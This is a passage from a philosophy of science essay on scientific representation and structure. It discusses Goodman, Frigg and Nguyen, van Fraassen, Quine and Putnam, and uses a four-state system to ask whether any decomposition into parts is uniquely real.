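The users begin with denotation, letting the machine stand for New Zealand's economy and one of the machine's pipes stand for household spending. They then open a valve that represents the tax cut, and the flow through the pipe rises by two litres a minute. Under the interpretation, the machine now exemplifies a rise in spending of two million units a minute. The key might convert each unit to 50 New Zealand dollars and each minute to a month, making the rise 100 million dollars a month. Finally, the users impute this property to the economy,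 representing it as one in which the tax cut would raise household spending by 100 million dollars a month.

Frigg and Nguyen state the theory more generally. If the model exemplifies properties P₁, …, Pₙ, the key K assigns to them a set of properties Q₁, …, Qₘ that the users may impute to the system:

K(P₁, …, Pₙ) = Q₁, …, Qₘ

The two lists can be identical, but they usually differ. On a world map with a scale of 1 to 20 million, Paris and New York are 29 centimetres apart, which the key converts into 5,800 kilometres. The key for a model ship is harder to find. Engineers tow the model through a tank and measure the resistance of the water, but they cannot just multiply the result by the ratio of the two ships' sizes, because the water's viscosity affects small models disproportionately.

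A false claim can still be part of a representation. If spending in New Zealand rose by only 20 million dollars a month, or fell, the users would still have represented the economy as one in which it rises by 100 million. They choose what the machine stands for and which key to use, but those choices don't determine how households respond to a tax cut. Similarly, someone who mistook the map's scale for 1 to 10 million would wrongly place Paris and New York 2,900 kilometres apart. Frigg and Nguyen call a representation faithful when the system has the properties that users impute to it.

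Users also need not impute every feature of a model to the world. Some climate models contain "flux adjustments", corrections that the calculations need but that nobody believes exist in the real climate. Users can leave these out of the key. Some models of radiation contain "advanced potentials", through which the future affects the present. Users who find this implausible but possible can include the feature in the key without imputing it.

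The two engineers' dispute begins only when one of them goes beyond using b to calculate the next state and imputes b, rather than c, to the system as a real part. Frigg and Nguyen's theory explains what such a claim would be, but not how to find out whether it is true.

### From many ways to no way

Goodman's remark about the man, the atoms and the fiddler could support three conclusions. The weakest is that every representation includes only some features of its subject. A stronger one is that several representations can be right even when they seem incompatible. The strongest is that the world is no particular way apart from our representations of it.

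According to the summary of "The Way the World Is" (1960) in *Theories of Pictorial Representation*, Goodman argued that the world is as many ways as people can truly describe, see or picture it, and that there is no such thing as *the* way it is. He denied that all these ways together make up the way the world is. We cannot combine them, he argued, because "and" joins sentences but cannot join a paragraph to a picture, and even if we could, the result would only be one more way the world is. In a later abstract, Goodman compares describing the world to describing "the number between two and seven", which is impossible because there are several such numbers.

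The argument against combination shows at most that no single description or picture could contain everything. Someone who thinks there is a way the world is need not believe that anyone could write it down, just as a plant can have more features than any botanist will ever list.

Goodman (1978), in *Ways of Worldmaking*, argues instead from true statements that contradict each other, such as "The sun always moves" and "The sun never moves." Most people would say that the sun moves relative to one frame of reference and is at rest relative to another, so both statements are true of the same world. Goodman objects that frames of reference belong to our systems of description, and that nothing can be said about how things are apart from all frames.

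Goodman also denies that there is a common material that each description organises in its own way. Calling something unstructured, or saying that it has no properties, already describes it. He had attacked one version of the idea of a common material in his 1941 doctoral dissertation, *A Study of Qualities*. Many philosophers thought that a person could be wrong about seeing an aeroplane but not about having a blue spot in the middle of their visual field. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* gives his counterexample. Someone looks at a ripe apple and judges that the spot is blue, then a few seconds later judges that it is red. Knowing that the apple cannot have changed colour, they may revise the first judgement. If even such reports can be revised, they cannot serve as a fixed foundation for everything else.

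For Goodman, people make new worlds out of older ones, mostly by dividing wholes into parts, putting parts together and sorting things into kinds. His geometrical example resembles the problem of decomposition. We can define a point as a class of volumes nested inside one another, as a pair of intersecting lines, or as three intersecting planes. These definitions work equally well for the points of everyday life. But a nest of volumes is not a pair of lines, so a point cannot be both in the same world.

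Goodman made a similar argument about kinds with an invented word, "grue". Something is grue if it is green and people examine it before a certain date, or if it is blue and they do not. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so expecting an emerald first examined after that date to be like the others could mean expecting it to be green or expecting it to be blue. Goodman thought we expect green out of habit, because we have often used "green" in successful predictions and have never used "grue". Lewis would say instead that green is more natural than grue, which Goodman denied when he chose to speak of "relevant" kinds rather than natural ones.

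### Whether selection leads to worldmaking

Every representation selects some features of a thing, but this does not show that the thing lacks those features until someone selects them. In Elgin's example, a naturalist points out poison ivy to companions in a wood and draws attention to the shape and shine of its leaves. Elgin remarks that if the naturalist had ignored the plant, it would still have had these features and would only have failed to serve as a sample of them.

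Goodman could answer that nothing has features before there are labels. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that having a property is just falling under a label, such as the word "blue". But this is a separate doctrine, and Frigg and Nguyen define exemplification without committing themselves to it. Goodman also limited what labels can do. In *Languages of Art* he wrote that we are free to choose among systems, but that once we have a system, it is a further question whether something we encounter is a desk. Likewise, an engineer may choose to describe the four-state system with b or with c, but neither choice changes which state follows Y.

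The argument from conflict is stronger, but the examples do not support everything Goodman wants to conclude from it. Where two descriptions clearly contradict each other, we can usually translate between them, and the translation shows that they have a common subject. An astronomer who treats the Earth as still and one who treats the Sun as still can agree about how the distance between the Earth and the Sun changes. Goodman considers this reply and thinks that once we begin to remove whatever our descriptions contribute, soon no world is left, but here the distances remain. He concedes that motion is a "rather pallid example" and finds a greater contrast between the views of Van Gogh and Canaletto, which nobody can translate into each other. But he also says that pictures are not literally true or false, so two paintings cannot contradict each other as statements can, and they do not give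 us conflicting truths about one world.

W. V. Quine, reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books, defended the special position of physics. Goodman had rejected the claim that every correct account of the world reduces to physics, since nobody knows how to reduce a James Joyce novel to it. Without relying on such a reduction, Quine argued that nothing happens without some change in the microphysical states of things, and that only physics aims to cover all such changes. This is a reason to treat the physical world as *the* world, but not to prefer b to c, because the two engineers agree about every physical change.

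### Did we make the stars?

Israel Scheffler, a colleague of Goodman's at Harvard, raised the best-known objection at a symposium in December 1979. *The wonderful worlds of Goodman* (Scheffler, 1980) argues that making a description does not make the thing described. People invented the word "star", but stars existed long before people did. We cannot study stars without using some description of them, but it does not follow that we made them.

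The objection shows that Goodman's word "world" is ambiguous. *Ways of Worldmaking* proposes that for many purposes we can treat correct descriptions and pictures as our worlds. People of course make many worlds in that sense, but the claim that we make a world of stars and planets needs a further argument.

Goodman replied at the same symposium with *On starmaking* (Goodman, 1980). He agreed that we do not make stars as a brickmaker makes bricks, but he thought we make them as we make constellations. The Big Dipper became a constellation when people grouped seven stars together, though nothing in the sky required them to. In the same way, he argued, people make stars by drawing certain boundaries rather than others. He answered the objection that stars are older than we are by saying that the time in which we date them also belongs to a description we made. In *On some worldly worries* (Goodman,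 1993), he still maintained that new descriptions can make old worlds.

The comparison with constellations is helpful, but it does not prove that we made the stars. The people who grouped the seven stars did not put them where they are. If they had grouped other stars instead, each of the seven would still have risen at the same time. Goodman can say that each star is itself a grouping, and that the things it groups are groupings too. He still has to explain why some descriptions succeed and others fail. He called his view "radical relativism under rigorous restraints" and held that only correct descriptions make worlds. He also held that the world depends on which descriptions are correct, so he could not explain their correctness by saying that they fit the world. His tests of correctness include valid reasoning and fair samples. But an astronomer who predicts that the Moon will cover a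 certain star at midnight can reason validly from fair samples and still be wrong. The astronomer needs concepts to make the observation, but those concepts do not determine whether the star disappears.

Goodman and Scheffler never settled the matter. After 14 years of exchanges, Scheffler wrote that Goodman had answered only the points in the original paper, not the further arguments in a later book. Scheffler published another response in *Some responses to Goodman's comments in starmaking* (Scheffler, 1997).

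Philosophers of science can use representation-as without taking a side on whether a system has one real structure. In *Models and Representation*, a survey of theories of modelling, Frigg and Nguyen (2017) assume that the systems scientists study exist, and are the way they are, independently of observers and what they think. They note that someone who rejects this assumption could still use much of the theory by treating the system as another representation. Bas van Fraassen also makes representation-as central to how models work, and he uses it to question what structural realists say about the structure of the world.

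Even if Scheffler is right about the stars, Goodman may be right about some decompositions. Nobody thinks there is a hidden fact about whether the seven stars of the Big Dipper are a separate constellation or only part of the Great Bear. Under rule 1, there may likewise be no hidden fact about whether b or c is the real second part of the four-state system. The transitions between the states do not depend on which one we choose, just as the positions of the stars do not depend on how we group them.

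## Van Fraassen: structure depends on how a thing is represented

Bas van Fraassen defends constructive empiricism, the view that science aims at theories that are correct about everything observable. On this view, people can accept a theory of electrons without believing that electrons exist. In two 2006 papers and the book *Scientific Representation* (2008), he asks how a mathematical model can represent anything in nature, observable or not. A model of a thunderstorm is not wet or loud and has no location. Many philosophers answer that the model represents the storm by sharing its structure. Van Fraassen thinks this makes sense only after somebody has represented the storm as made of certain parts.

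### Using one thing to represent another

Like Goodman, van Fraassen begins with pictures. One of his examples is a caricature of the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck with his bald, moustached head on a peacock's body. Viewers can tell from the face who the target is. Ghins explains in *The structural view of representation* that people who associate peacocks with vanity will also see that the artist has represented Bismarck as vain, whether or not he was.

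Van Fraassen's main principle, which Frisch quotes from the book in *Users, Structures, and Representation*, is that a thing represents only in the sense that people use, make or take it to represent something "as thus and so". Ghins illustrates this with a chart from the Marshall Islands, made of tied sticks with shells at some of the crossings. The shells stand for islands, and the arrangement of the sticks shows how the islands disturb the ocean swell. Nobody could discover this by examining the chart. Someone who knows the code must still know which shell stands for the island they are on, which the chart doesn't show either. "I am here" is an indexical statement, one whose truth depends on who makes it and where.

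Mathematical models need users for the same reason. Lange, in *Structuralism with an empiricist face?*, a review of van Fraassen's book, gives two laws with the same form. A hot cylinder inside a layer of insulation loses heat at a rate proportional to

L(T₁ − T₂) / ln(b/a)

where L is the cylinder's length, a its radius, b the outer radius of the insulation, and T₁ and T₂ the temperatures of the cylinder and of the outside of the insulation. If we replace the temperatures with voltages, the same expression gives, up to a constant, the electric charge on a conducting cylinder. The formula alone therefore represents neither heat nor charge.

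Users also decide which features of a model to take seriously, as climate scientists do with flux adjustments. In Frisch's example, physicists who model an electric charge as a single point ignore the infinite mass the model gives it, because no finite force could move such an object.

### From a thing to a set of parts

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach raised the problem in a 1920 book on relativity. To pair the points of one set with the points of another, we must first specify both sets. The equations of a physical theory specify the mathematical set, but Reichenbach found nothing that specifies the physical set in the same way. Van Fraassen admits that he overlooked this problem in *The Scientific Image* (1980), where he wrote as if observable things could be isomorphic to parts of a model.

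Van Fraassen (2006), in *Representation*, presents the problem as an argument with a realist. The realist says that a mathematical structure represents a thunderstorm accurately because some mapping between the two preserves the relations. But a mapping pairs the members of one set with members of another, and a thunderstorm is not a set.

The realist replies that the storm has parts, which form a set, and that the parts stand in relations, which we can treat as sets of pairs or longer sequences. The storm therefore gives us a structure:

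S(A) = ⟨S₁, S₂⟩

Here S₁ is the set of the storm's parts and S₂ is the family of relations among them. B is accurate if S(A) is isomorphic to B or to some portion of it (the realist may also allow looser kinds of matching). Van Fraassen accepts that these sets exist if the storm does. But S(A) is a mathematical object, just as B is, so the realist's explanation of how a mathematical object can represent a storm assumes that S(A) already represents it.

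A meteorologist can divide a storm into currents of air, cubic kilometres, or droplets and crystals of ice, so "the set of parts" does not pick out one set. Van Fraassen uses this point against the realist, who might say that S(A) is special because it contains *the* parts of the storm. To choose a set is to represent the storm as consisting of the members of that set. The link between A and S(A) is therefore a case of representation-as, which the realist had hoped to avoid in explaining representation.

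The four-state system shows how much can depend on the choice. Let its parts be two bits, and say that one bit affects another if the second bit's next value depends on the first bit's present value. A bit can also affect itself. Rule 2 then gives three different structures:

| Parts | Law under rule 2 | What affects what |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | Next a is 0; next b is b | b affects b |
| a and c | Next a is 0; next c is a XOR c | a affects c; c affects c |
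| b and c | Next b is b; next c is b | b affects b; b affects c |

No two of these structures are isomorphic. The first contains one pair and the others contain two. In the second, both pairs end at the same bit, while in the third they start from the same bit. A model might have two elements, one of which affects itself, and no other influences. It would have the same structure as the system when divided into a and b, but not when divided in either of the other ways. Anyone who asks whether the model and the system share a structure has to say which parts they mean.

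### The appeal to natural joints

The realist can also reply that some divisions of the storm are natural and others arbitrary, much as Lewis said of relations, and that S(A) should contain the natural parts. Van Fraassen calls this a postulate and doubts that it means anything. He thinks "natural" gets its meaning only from its role in the realist's reply. If a natural division is just whichever division a model has to match, then saying that one exists only repeats that the realist needs one. He makes a similar complaint about the gas law, PV = rT. Suppose someone asks what connects the letters to a gas. He says they learn nothing from being told that there are real quantities P*, V* and T*, and that the law is true when the letters refer to them.

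This is too quick as an objection to Lewis. Lange agrees that naturalness needs some content of its own, but he points out that Lewis uses the idea elsewhere, for instance in his account of laws of nature. Lewis is also willing to leave it undefined, and every theory leaves some of its terms undefined. *Having an interpretation* (Horsten 2010) describes van Fraassen's further worry that, even if some properties are natural, we need an explanation of how our words come to refer to those properties rather than to others.

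In practice, as Frisch notes, the kinds that scientists use outside the most fundamental theories are poor candidates for natural kinds. Vos (2021), in *Structuralism and the Quest for Lost Reality*, takes a related example from Frigg and Nguyen. Engineers who model an aeroplane wing do not try to match the fundamental structure of its matter, so the existence of such a structure would not explain how their model represents the wing. These points suggest that most models represent their subjects without relying on joints in nature, though they don't prove that nature has none.

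### Data models

Van Fraassen answers that scientists never have to connect a model to something they have not yet described. He thinks Reichenbach was wrong to look for a connection that would hold before any description. In practice, scientists compare a theory with a data model, and they already describe the phenomenon when they make the data model.

Van Fraassen explains this with the double-slit experiment, in which light passes through two narrow slits, A and B, and lands on a screen. In a modern version, the source is so weak that spots appear on the screen one at a time. The experimenters divide the screen into small areas and record the proportion of hits in each, with only slit A open, with only slit B open, and with both open. For example, rel<sub>A</sub>(50, 17) is the proportion of the first 50 hits that landed in area 17 when only slit A was open.

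A program smooths the three sets of proportions in these records into three probability functions: p for both slits, p<sub>A</sub> for slit A and p<sub>B</sub> for slit B. The data model consists of these functions rather than the records. The smoothing involves a prediction that the functions would also fit the results if somebody repeated the experiment, and this prediction might be wrong.

Theories now have something to match. One theory treats p as a mixture of the other two functions:

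p(x) = w p<sub>A</sub>(x) + (1 − w) p<sub>B</sub>(x)

The number w, between 0 and 1, is the share of the hits that come through slit A. On this theory, an area that receives 2 per cent of the hits when only one slit is open, whichever slit it is, should also receive 2 per cent when both are open. But with both open, dark bands appear where almost nothing lands, so the theory is wrong. All three functions fit a model of the kind used in quantum mechanics, which allows the contributions of the two slits to cancel.

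The experimenters chose to record where the spots landed, but nothing about the phenomenon required this choice. They could have recorded when each one arrived, or used larger or smaller areas. A data model also contains nothing that ties it to one phenomenon, since the same exponential curve could summarise the growth of a bacterial colony or a savings account. The curve is a data model of the colony because of how somebody collected the figures and what they wanted to know. This is why van Fraassen classes "This curve represents the growth of that colony" as an indexical statement, like "I am here" on the Marshall Islands chart.

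Frisch points out that the user therefore contributes twice, first by representing the phenomenon as having a certain structure, and then by taking a theoretical model to represent the phenomenon as structured that way.

### Whether theories lose contact with reality

On this account, the matching is between two mathematical structures. A critic may conclude that theories fit only our descriptions of deer, storms and light, not the things themselves. Van Fraassen raises this objection to his own view, and Vos calls it "the problem of lost reality".

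Suppose an ecologist has graphed the growth of the deer population in Princeton, and a theory fits the graph. Van Fraassen agrees that whether the theory fits the graph is a different question from whether it fits the actual deer, because a graph can be wrong. But the ecologist cannot treat the questions as different while she accepts this graph as her account of how the population grew. If she said that the theory fits the graph but perhaps not the deer, she would in effect be saying, "The population grew like this, but for all I know it did not grow like this."

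The philosopher G. E. Moore drew attention to sentences such as "It is raining, but I do not believe that it is raining." Such a sentence can be true of a person, but that person cannot sensibly assert it. Van Fraassen uses the term "pragmatic tautology" for a statement that could have been false but that the speaker cannot coherently deny. One of his examples is the statement that our sentence "Electrons are negatively charged" is true exactly when electrons have a negative charge. The word "electrons" might have meant sheep, but people who use it as we do cannot coherently deny the statement. In the same way, he argues, the ecologist cannot separate the claim that the theory fits the deer from the claim that it fits the deer as she represents them.

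The answer covers only one person at one time. A colleague can say without paradox that the theory fits the ecologist's graph but that she missed the deer that feed at night. Frisch accepts this, and adds that the colleague must be comparing the graph with the colleague's own description of the deer. The ecologist may come to agree and give up her graph. Lange sees in van Fraassen's view the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars's idea that scientists can question any of their claims, but not all of them at once.

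According to Vos, James Nguyen has argued that the reasoning is unsound. One reason to doubt it is that people can represent a thing in a way they do not believe it to be. The artist who drew Bismarck as a peacock did not think Bismarck had feathers. The same can be true of data models. If the ecologist's smoothed curve gives 151.4 deer for one spring, she can say that the theory fits the curve exactly but the herd only roughly. Van Fraassen could answer that she accepts the curve only as an approximate summary, and that the theory fits the herd to the same approximation. This seems right, but it makes the argument depend on what she believes about the deer, and not just on her using a graph to represent them.

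Vos has a different objection. Even if the argument succeeds, it only restricts what people can assert. It does not solve the original puzzle of how a model can have a structural relation to something that is not a structure. Van Fraassen would say that no such relation exists apart from people who use the model. But the fact that nobody can coherently doubt their own graph does not explain why some graphs of the deer are right and others wrong.

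Ghins's explanation is that scientists select a few of a thing's many properties, and the selected properties are real if the thing has them. An astronomer who lists the orbital periods of the planets ignores their colours, but Venus really does take about 225 days to go round the Sun and Mars about 687. The data model is correct because the planets have these periods. Ghins also gives the example of using a photograph of his grandmother to represent his great-aunt. The user can choose the target and the code, but the photograph misrepresents his great-aunt because her nose was larger than his grandmother's.

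Much of this is compatible with van Fraassen's view. He agrees with the realist that we can correctly describe parts of nature and say how they are related to mathematical objects, but he thinks the realist goes wrong by trying to remove the "we" from this statement. Ghins explains better than van Fraassen why a data model is correct. But Ghins doesn't identify a privileged selection of properties, and he says himself that people can select many structures in the same phenomenon.

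Some other replies avoid the pragmatic tautology. According to Vos's survey, Gabriele Contessa accepts that physical systems have a structure of their own, while F. A. Muller uses ordinary linguistic reference to connect the sentences that are true in a model to the world. Vos rejects Contessa's reply because an account of modelling should not depend on what the world is metaphysically like, and he finds Muller's incomplete because it does not analyse reference. Vos also distinguishes the question of how a physical thing can stand in a structural relation at all from the question of which relation it stands in. He offers an answer to the first question but leaves the second open, although the two engineers disagree about the second.

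### Putnam's paradox

Van Fraassen uses the same ideas against Putnam's argument that any consistent theory is true on some interpretation, provided the world contains enough things. His example, as Frisch describes it, is a blank sheet of paper. Its surface has so many tiny bumps that some way of pairing them with the streets and landmarks of Paris makes the sheet a perfect map of the city.

According to Horsten, van Fraassen thinks Putnam's argument moves from the existence of an interpretation to the claim that we have one. On van Fraassen's view, we have one only if we can describe both the words and the things they stand for, and say which word goes with which thing. For example, the bumps on a sheet of paper can be paired with the streets of Paris, but a tourist can't use the sheet to find the Louvre if nobody can say which bump goes with which street. Van Fraassen puts this as a dilemma.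 If we can't describe the world, we can't give the theory an interpretation, so we have nothing to call true. If we can describe the world, we can give an interpretation under which the theory may turn out false. In the same way, once somebody says which bump is the Louvre and which is the Eiffel Tower, the sheet can be wrong about the distance between them.

Van Fraassen answers the objection that the description of the world needs an interpretation too, and so on without end, by saying, in a phrase Lange quotes, that "we already have a language that we live in." Lange compares this to Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation of it. People can measure the temperature of a metal bar without first interpreting the word "temperature", although they may later find a reason to question what their thermometer measures.

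Horsten thinks this leaves unexplained how words come to refer to anything. Speakers of English cannot coherently deny that "blue" denotes blue things, so van Fraassen has shown that we need not worry that our words refer to the wrong things. He concludes that there is no further problem about how a word gets its reference. But how a child learns to refer to things, and how a community establishes what its words refer to, are substantial and partly empirical questions. Horsten mentions pointing, the passing on of names from speaker to speaker, and the authority of experts, and he thinks philosophers can describe all of these without appealing to natural properties. He also points out that children can use a language long before they can describe an interpretation of it, so having an interpretation cannot require being able to describe one.

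Frisch sees a problem with van Fraassen's emphasis on use. If a model represents only what somebody uses it to represent, a theory might seem to cover only the phenomena that scientists have modelled. Van Fraassen considers a colony of bacteria that grew in Antarctica before there were people. He says a theory of growth is adequate to the colony as long as one of its solutions would fit the colony's growth if somebody used it to represent that growth. Frisch accepts this case because biologists already model other colonies, and their practice settles what would count as modelling this one.

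He does not extend the point to the quantum mechanics of a body of water. The equation for such a system would have about 10<sup>25</sup> variables. Nobody can solve it, and scientists have no practice of matching a solution to waves or the spread of a dye. Frisch concludes that quantum mechanics does not represent water waves, even if the equation has a solution. Many physicists would find this hard to accept. They could reply that the water has a definite microscopic structure whether or not anyone can model it, but Frisch points out that this reply reintroduces the privileged structure that van Fraassen rejects.

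### Structuralism for an empiricist

Van Fraassen keeps the slogan that all we know is structure, but he gives it a weaker meaning. In his "empiricist structuralism", science represents observable phenomena as fitting into abstract models, and we can describe these models only up to isomorphism. Predictive ability is what accumulates as theories replace one another. Worrall said that Fresnel was right about the structure of light. An empiricist structuralist can say instead that Maxwell's theory preserved Fresnel's successful predictions about how much light a surface reflects, without claiming anything about light itself.

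Van Fraassen also objects to ontic structural realism in his other 2006 paper, *Structure: Its Substance and Shadow*. Structural realists used to contrast a thing's structure with its unknown nature. If structure is all there is, this contrast disappears, and he sees no difference between ontic structural realism and ordinary scientific realism. Horsten calls this a fair and important observation.

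One can accept van Fraassen's account of representation and reject his empiricism. Lange sees no reason why the descriptions we already rely on must be about observable things, since scientists use theories about unobservable things to turn raw measurements into data models. Frisch suggests that a realist could replace the data model with a fuller description of the phenomenon that includes its unobservable parts. The argument about A and S(A) is therefore no reason to doubt that electrons exist. It applies to animals and engines as much as to atoms, because we can divide all of them in several ways.

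### Whether descriptions of parts can be true

If van Fraassen's argument succeeds, a thing does not by itself determine which division into parts and relations a model has to match, so somebody has to select one. Statements about the parts can still be true or false, and van Fraassen accepts this. He says that his theory does not make science a study of the world as we represent it. For example, someone who says that snow is purple has made a false claim about actual snow.

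Thomson-Jones, in *Structuralism About Scientific Representation*, suggests a reading of claims about structure that fits this well. On this reading, a thing has a certain structure if it can be divided into parts that have certain properties and stand in certain relations. One thing can then have many structures, and Thomson-Jones thinks that an object with only one would be unusual, if there are any. A claim that a thing has a particular structure can still be false. For example, the claim that the four-state system can be divided into two bits that affect each other is true under rule 1, because b and c exchange values at every step, but false under rule 2, because the table of influences shows that the bits don't both affect each other in any of the three divisions. The claim also avoids Newman's objection, because it specifies a particular relation instead of saying only that some relation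 exists.

The argument also does not prove that no division is the real one. A realist can grant that people choose which parts to model and still hold that one choice would match nature's own division. Van Fraassen objects that the phrase "nature's own division" has no clear content and that we can explain the success of models without it. Someone who finds Lewis's idea of naturalness clear enough need not give it up.

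The pragmatic tautology cannot settle the matter either way. The first engineer, who believes that b is a real part and c is not, cannot coherently say that, for all she knows, this is false. But the second engineer holds the opposite belief and is in the same position, and they cannot both be right. Van Fraassen himself warns that if we treated sentences like Moore's as contradictions, we would have to conclude that whatever we believe is true.

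## Whether several adequate decompositions rule out a real one

One engineer says that b is the real second part of the four-state system, and the other says that c is. They cannot both be right, but they could both be wrong. The argument from plurality tries to show that they are, because their descriptions do equally well:

1. Two decompositions of a system are equally adequate.
2. They cannot both be the system's real structure.
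3. If one of them were, some fact would make it so.
4. Any such fact would show in the standard of adequacy.
5. So neither is the system's real structure.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Suppose the division into a and b were the real structure under rule 1. Then the division into a and c would not be the real structure, and some fact would favour b over c. That fact would make the first engineer's description better by whatever standard we are using, but the two descriptions do equally well. The same reasoning rules out the division into a and c. Van Fraassen draws the weaker conclusion that somebody has to choose which parts a model should match, and doesn't say that every choice is mistaken.

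The argument excludes only decompositions that have an equally adequate rival. If the standard is prediction, all three divisions of the four-state system are equally adequate, so none of them is the real structure. If the standard also requires the parts to run independently, the division into a and b has no equally adequate rival under rule 2, so the argument does not exclude it.

Even if the argument rules out every decomposition as the real one, the system may still have structure. A system that follows rule 2 can be divided into independent parts and one that follows rule 1 cannot, regardless of which division we prefer. Similarly, there is no single correct way to slice a cake, but the slices together always weigh as much as the whole.

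### Breaking the tie

Two decompositions that fit equally well by one standard may not do so by a stricter one. Statisticians who look for causes often assume that when two quantities vary together, one affects the other or something else affects both. Spirtes states a version of this principle, the weak causal Markov assumption. By this standard, the positions of his two particles are a better choice of variables than the mixed quantities C and D. He supposes that in a large population of such pairs, the first position gives no information about the second. But C is twice the first position plus the second, and D is the first plus twice the second, so a higher first position raises both. If each position has a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, C and D each have a variance of 2² + 1² = 5. Their covariance is (2 × 1) + (1 × 2) = 4, so their correlation is 4/5, or 0.8. Neither affects the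 other, and a description that contains only C and D includes nothing else that could explain the correlation.

This result depends on how the particles start out. In a population where C and D were independent and equally spread out, the positions would have a correlation of −0.8, and the same assumption would favour C and D. Spirtes also mentions that we can keep variables that are correlated at the start by adding a double-headed arrow, which stands for an earlier common cause. We can then keep the description with C and D, but it requires an extra assumption.

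Such standards help a realist only if they identify what is real, not just what is convenient to work with. Under rule 1, standards based only on the system's transitions cannot help, because the transitions support b and c equally. To choose between b and c, a realist has to look at something else, such as what the system is made of.

### Whether both can be real

Two decompositions cannot each be a system's only real structure, but they could both be real if a system can have more than one. Hilary Putnam defended a similar view, which he called conceptual relativity. He imagined a world of three individuals and asked how many objects it contains. Most people would answer three. But some Polish logicians held that any two things make up a further thing, their sum, as two halves make up an apple. By their count there are seven objects: the three individuals, three sums of two individuals,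 and one sum of all three. In general, a world of n individuals contains 2ⁿ − 1 objects on this count. Putnam thought there was no fact about the number of objects until someone had decided what to count as an object.

A critic can reply that if "object" means the same in both answers, the answers contradict each other and at least one is false. If it means different things, the answers conflict no more than the statements that a room contains three couples and that it contains six people. In that case, the example does not show that contradictory accounts can both be true. But it is still a problem for the argument from plurality, because two accounts that looked like rivals turn out to be compatible. The engineers' dispute could end the same way. Someone who counts every even split of the four states as a bit will find three bits in the system, a, b and c, any two of which determine the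 third.

Realism does not obviously require a single correct description. Hartry Field, a realist about the physical world, denied that only one description of it could be true and complete, because other creatures might use concepts we could not define in our language. Putnam attacked realism in the 1970s and later returned to a form of it. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he still denied that any representation of objects and their properties was uniquely correct.

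Pluralist realists hold that several ways of dividing things up are real at once. John Dupré argues that organisms resemble one another in many ways, and what we want to know determines which resemblances matter. Botanists used to put onions and garlic in the lily family. That classification doesn't interest a cook, who groups them by flavour, but both groupings are based on real similarities.

Chakravartty's account of causal properties suggests how one thing could have several structures. An object's properties dispose it to enter into many relations, but it displays only some of them at any moment, and he thinks a structure exists only where the relations actually hold. A salt crystal dissolves in water and lets light through, and someone studying how it dissolves will describe different relations from someone studying its optics. In later work, he argues that properties cluster in many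 ways, and that scientists with different interests can sort them into different kinds without being wrong about the properties.

Pluralism works only for claims that do not exclude each other. A pluralist can accept that b and c are both real parts, but not that b is real and c is not. If one engineer predicted that pressing a button would stop the system and the other predicted that it would not, at most one could be right, whatever their interests. Pluralists also need a limit on which relations count as real, or they will have to accept the arbitrary relation among the four coins. Botanists and cooks can both use their groupings to predict something about an onion they have not yet examined, but nobody can predict anything about the quarter from its pairing with the dime.

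### Facts that the evidence does not settle

Someone who still believes in one real division can reply that the fact that decides which one is real need not affect which decompositions count as adequate. W. V. Quine thought that evidence can fail to settle a choice for two different reasons. *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* explains the difference using pairs of contradictory accounts, one of them true, that fit the same possible evidence. The choice between them is only underdetermined by the evidence if some fact determines which is true, and indeterminate if no fact does.

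Theories that give the universe different geometries are an example of underdetermination. One might describe space as curved, while its rival describes it as flat and adds that bodies shrink and stretch as they move. Quine thought that a fact settles which theory is right, even if no possible evidence could reveal it. But he thought that no fact settles the choice between two translation manuals that both fit everything the speakers of a foreign language do. One manual might translate a word as "rabbit" and the other as "undetached part of a rabbit", with adjustments elsewhere to make up for the difference. For Quine, the manuals are physically equivalent, meaning compatible with exactly the same arrangements of basic physical states, whereas the theories of space are not, although they agree about all the evidence.

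Suppose the four-state system is inside a sealed box with one lamp for each state. The box could contain two switches whose positions correspond to a and b, two switches whose positions correspond to a and c, or a single dial with four settings. We cannot tell from the lamps, but there is a fact about what is in the box. So if adequacy means predicting the lamps, two decompositions can be equally adequate even when a fact about the box's contents decides between them. But if the box contains a dial, the engineers can agree about everything inside and still disagree about whether b or c is real. On Quine's view, the choice between b and c would then seem to be indeterminate.

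Finding switches for a and b would not necessarily end the dispute. The second engineer could reply that c is a physical condition too, since it is 0 when the switches match and 1 when they do not. The engineers would then be arguing about whether a real part must be separately movable. A follower of Lewis could even hold that b is more natural than c if the box contains a dial. That view is consistent, but examining the dial could not support it.

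One could also deny that a division needs a fact to make it real. *Quine's Indeterminacy* (2014) describes Quine's cases of indeterminacy as ones where one of two physically equivalent accounts is true, although no fact makes it true rather than the other. This sounds absurd if reference is a hidden natural relation between words and things, but the article argues that Quine did not think of it that way and would risk contradicting himself if he did. He holds that his own word "rabbit" refers to rabbits, that one could correctly interpret his neighbour Smith's "rabbit" as referring to cabbages, and that he and Smith do not differ in any relevant physical or behavioural way. If the box contains a dial, the first engineer may likewise speak truly, in her own terms, when she calls b a part. But the second engineer speaks just as truly about c, so denying that a fact is needed does not give the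 realist a privileged decomposition.

Not everyone accepts Quine's distinction between underdetermination and indeterminacy. The article on underdetermination argues that it commits him to a distinction he rejected, between truths that depend only on meaning and truths that also depend on the world. Someone who gives up Quine's distinction might insist that a physical fact settles every choice of this kind, or hold that there are no facts beyond the evidence. If there are no facts beyond the evidence, any deciding fact would have to show in a standard that covered all possible evidence. For those who think there are such facts, the premise is more plausible when the standard covers a system's entire physical make-up than when it covers only the lamps.

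### What adequate descriptions share

A realist can also accept that neither decomposition is the real structure and look for it in what they have in common. Physicists reason in this way about coordinates. In the theory of relativity, observers who move relative to one another disagree about how far apart two events are in space and time. One observer may find two events 5 years and 3 light-years apart. Somebody who travels from one event to the other at three-fifths of the speed of light finds them 4 years and 0 light-years apart. But if each subtracts the square of the distance from the square of the time, both get the same result:

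5² − 3² = 4² − 0² = 16

This quantity is invariant, meaning it is the same in every adequate description. Physicists usually take it, rather than either observer's times and distances, to describe how the events are related independently of any observer. Structural realists reason similarly when they look for what Fresnel's and Maxwell's theories have in common.

Under rule 1, swapping states Y and Z turns the first engineer's description into the second's without changing any transition. The swap replaces b with c but leaves a unchanged, because a is 1 in both states. So a is invariant, and the choice between b and c is a matter of convention.

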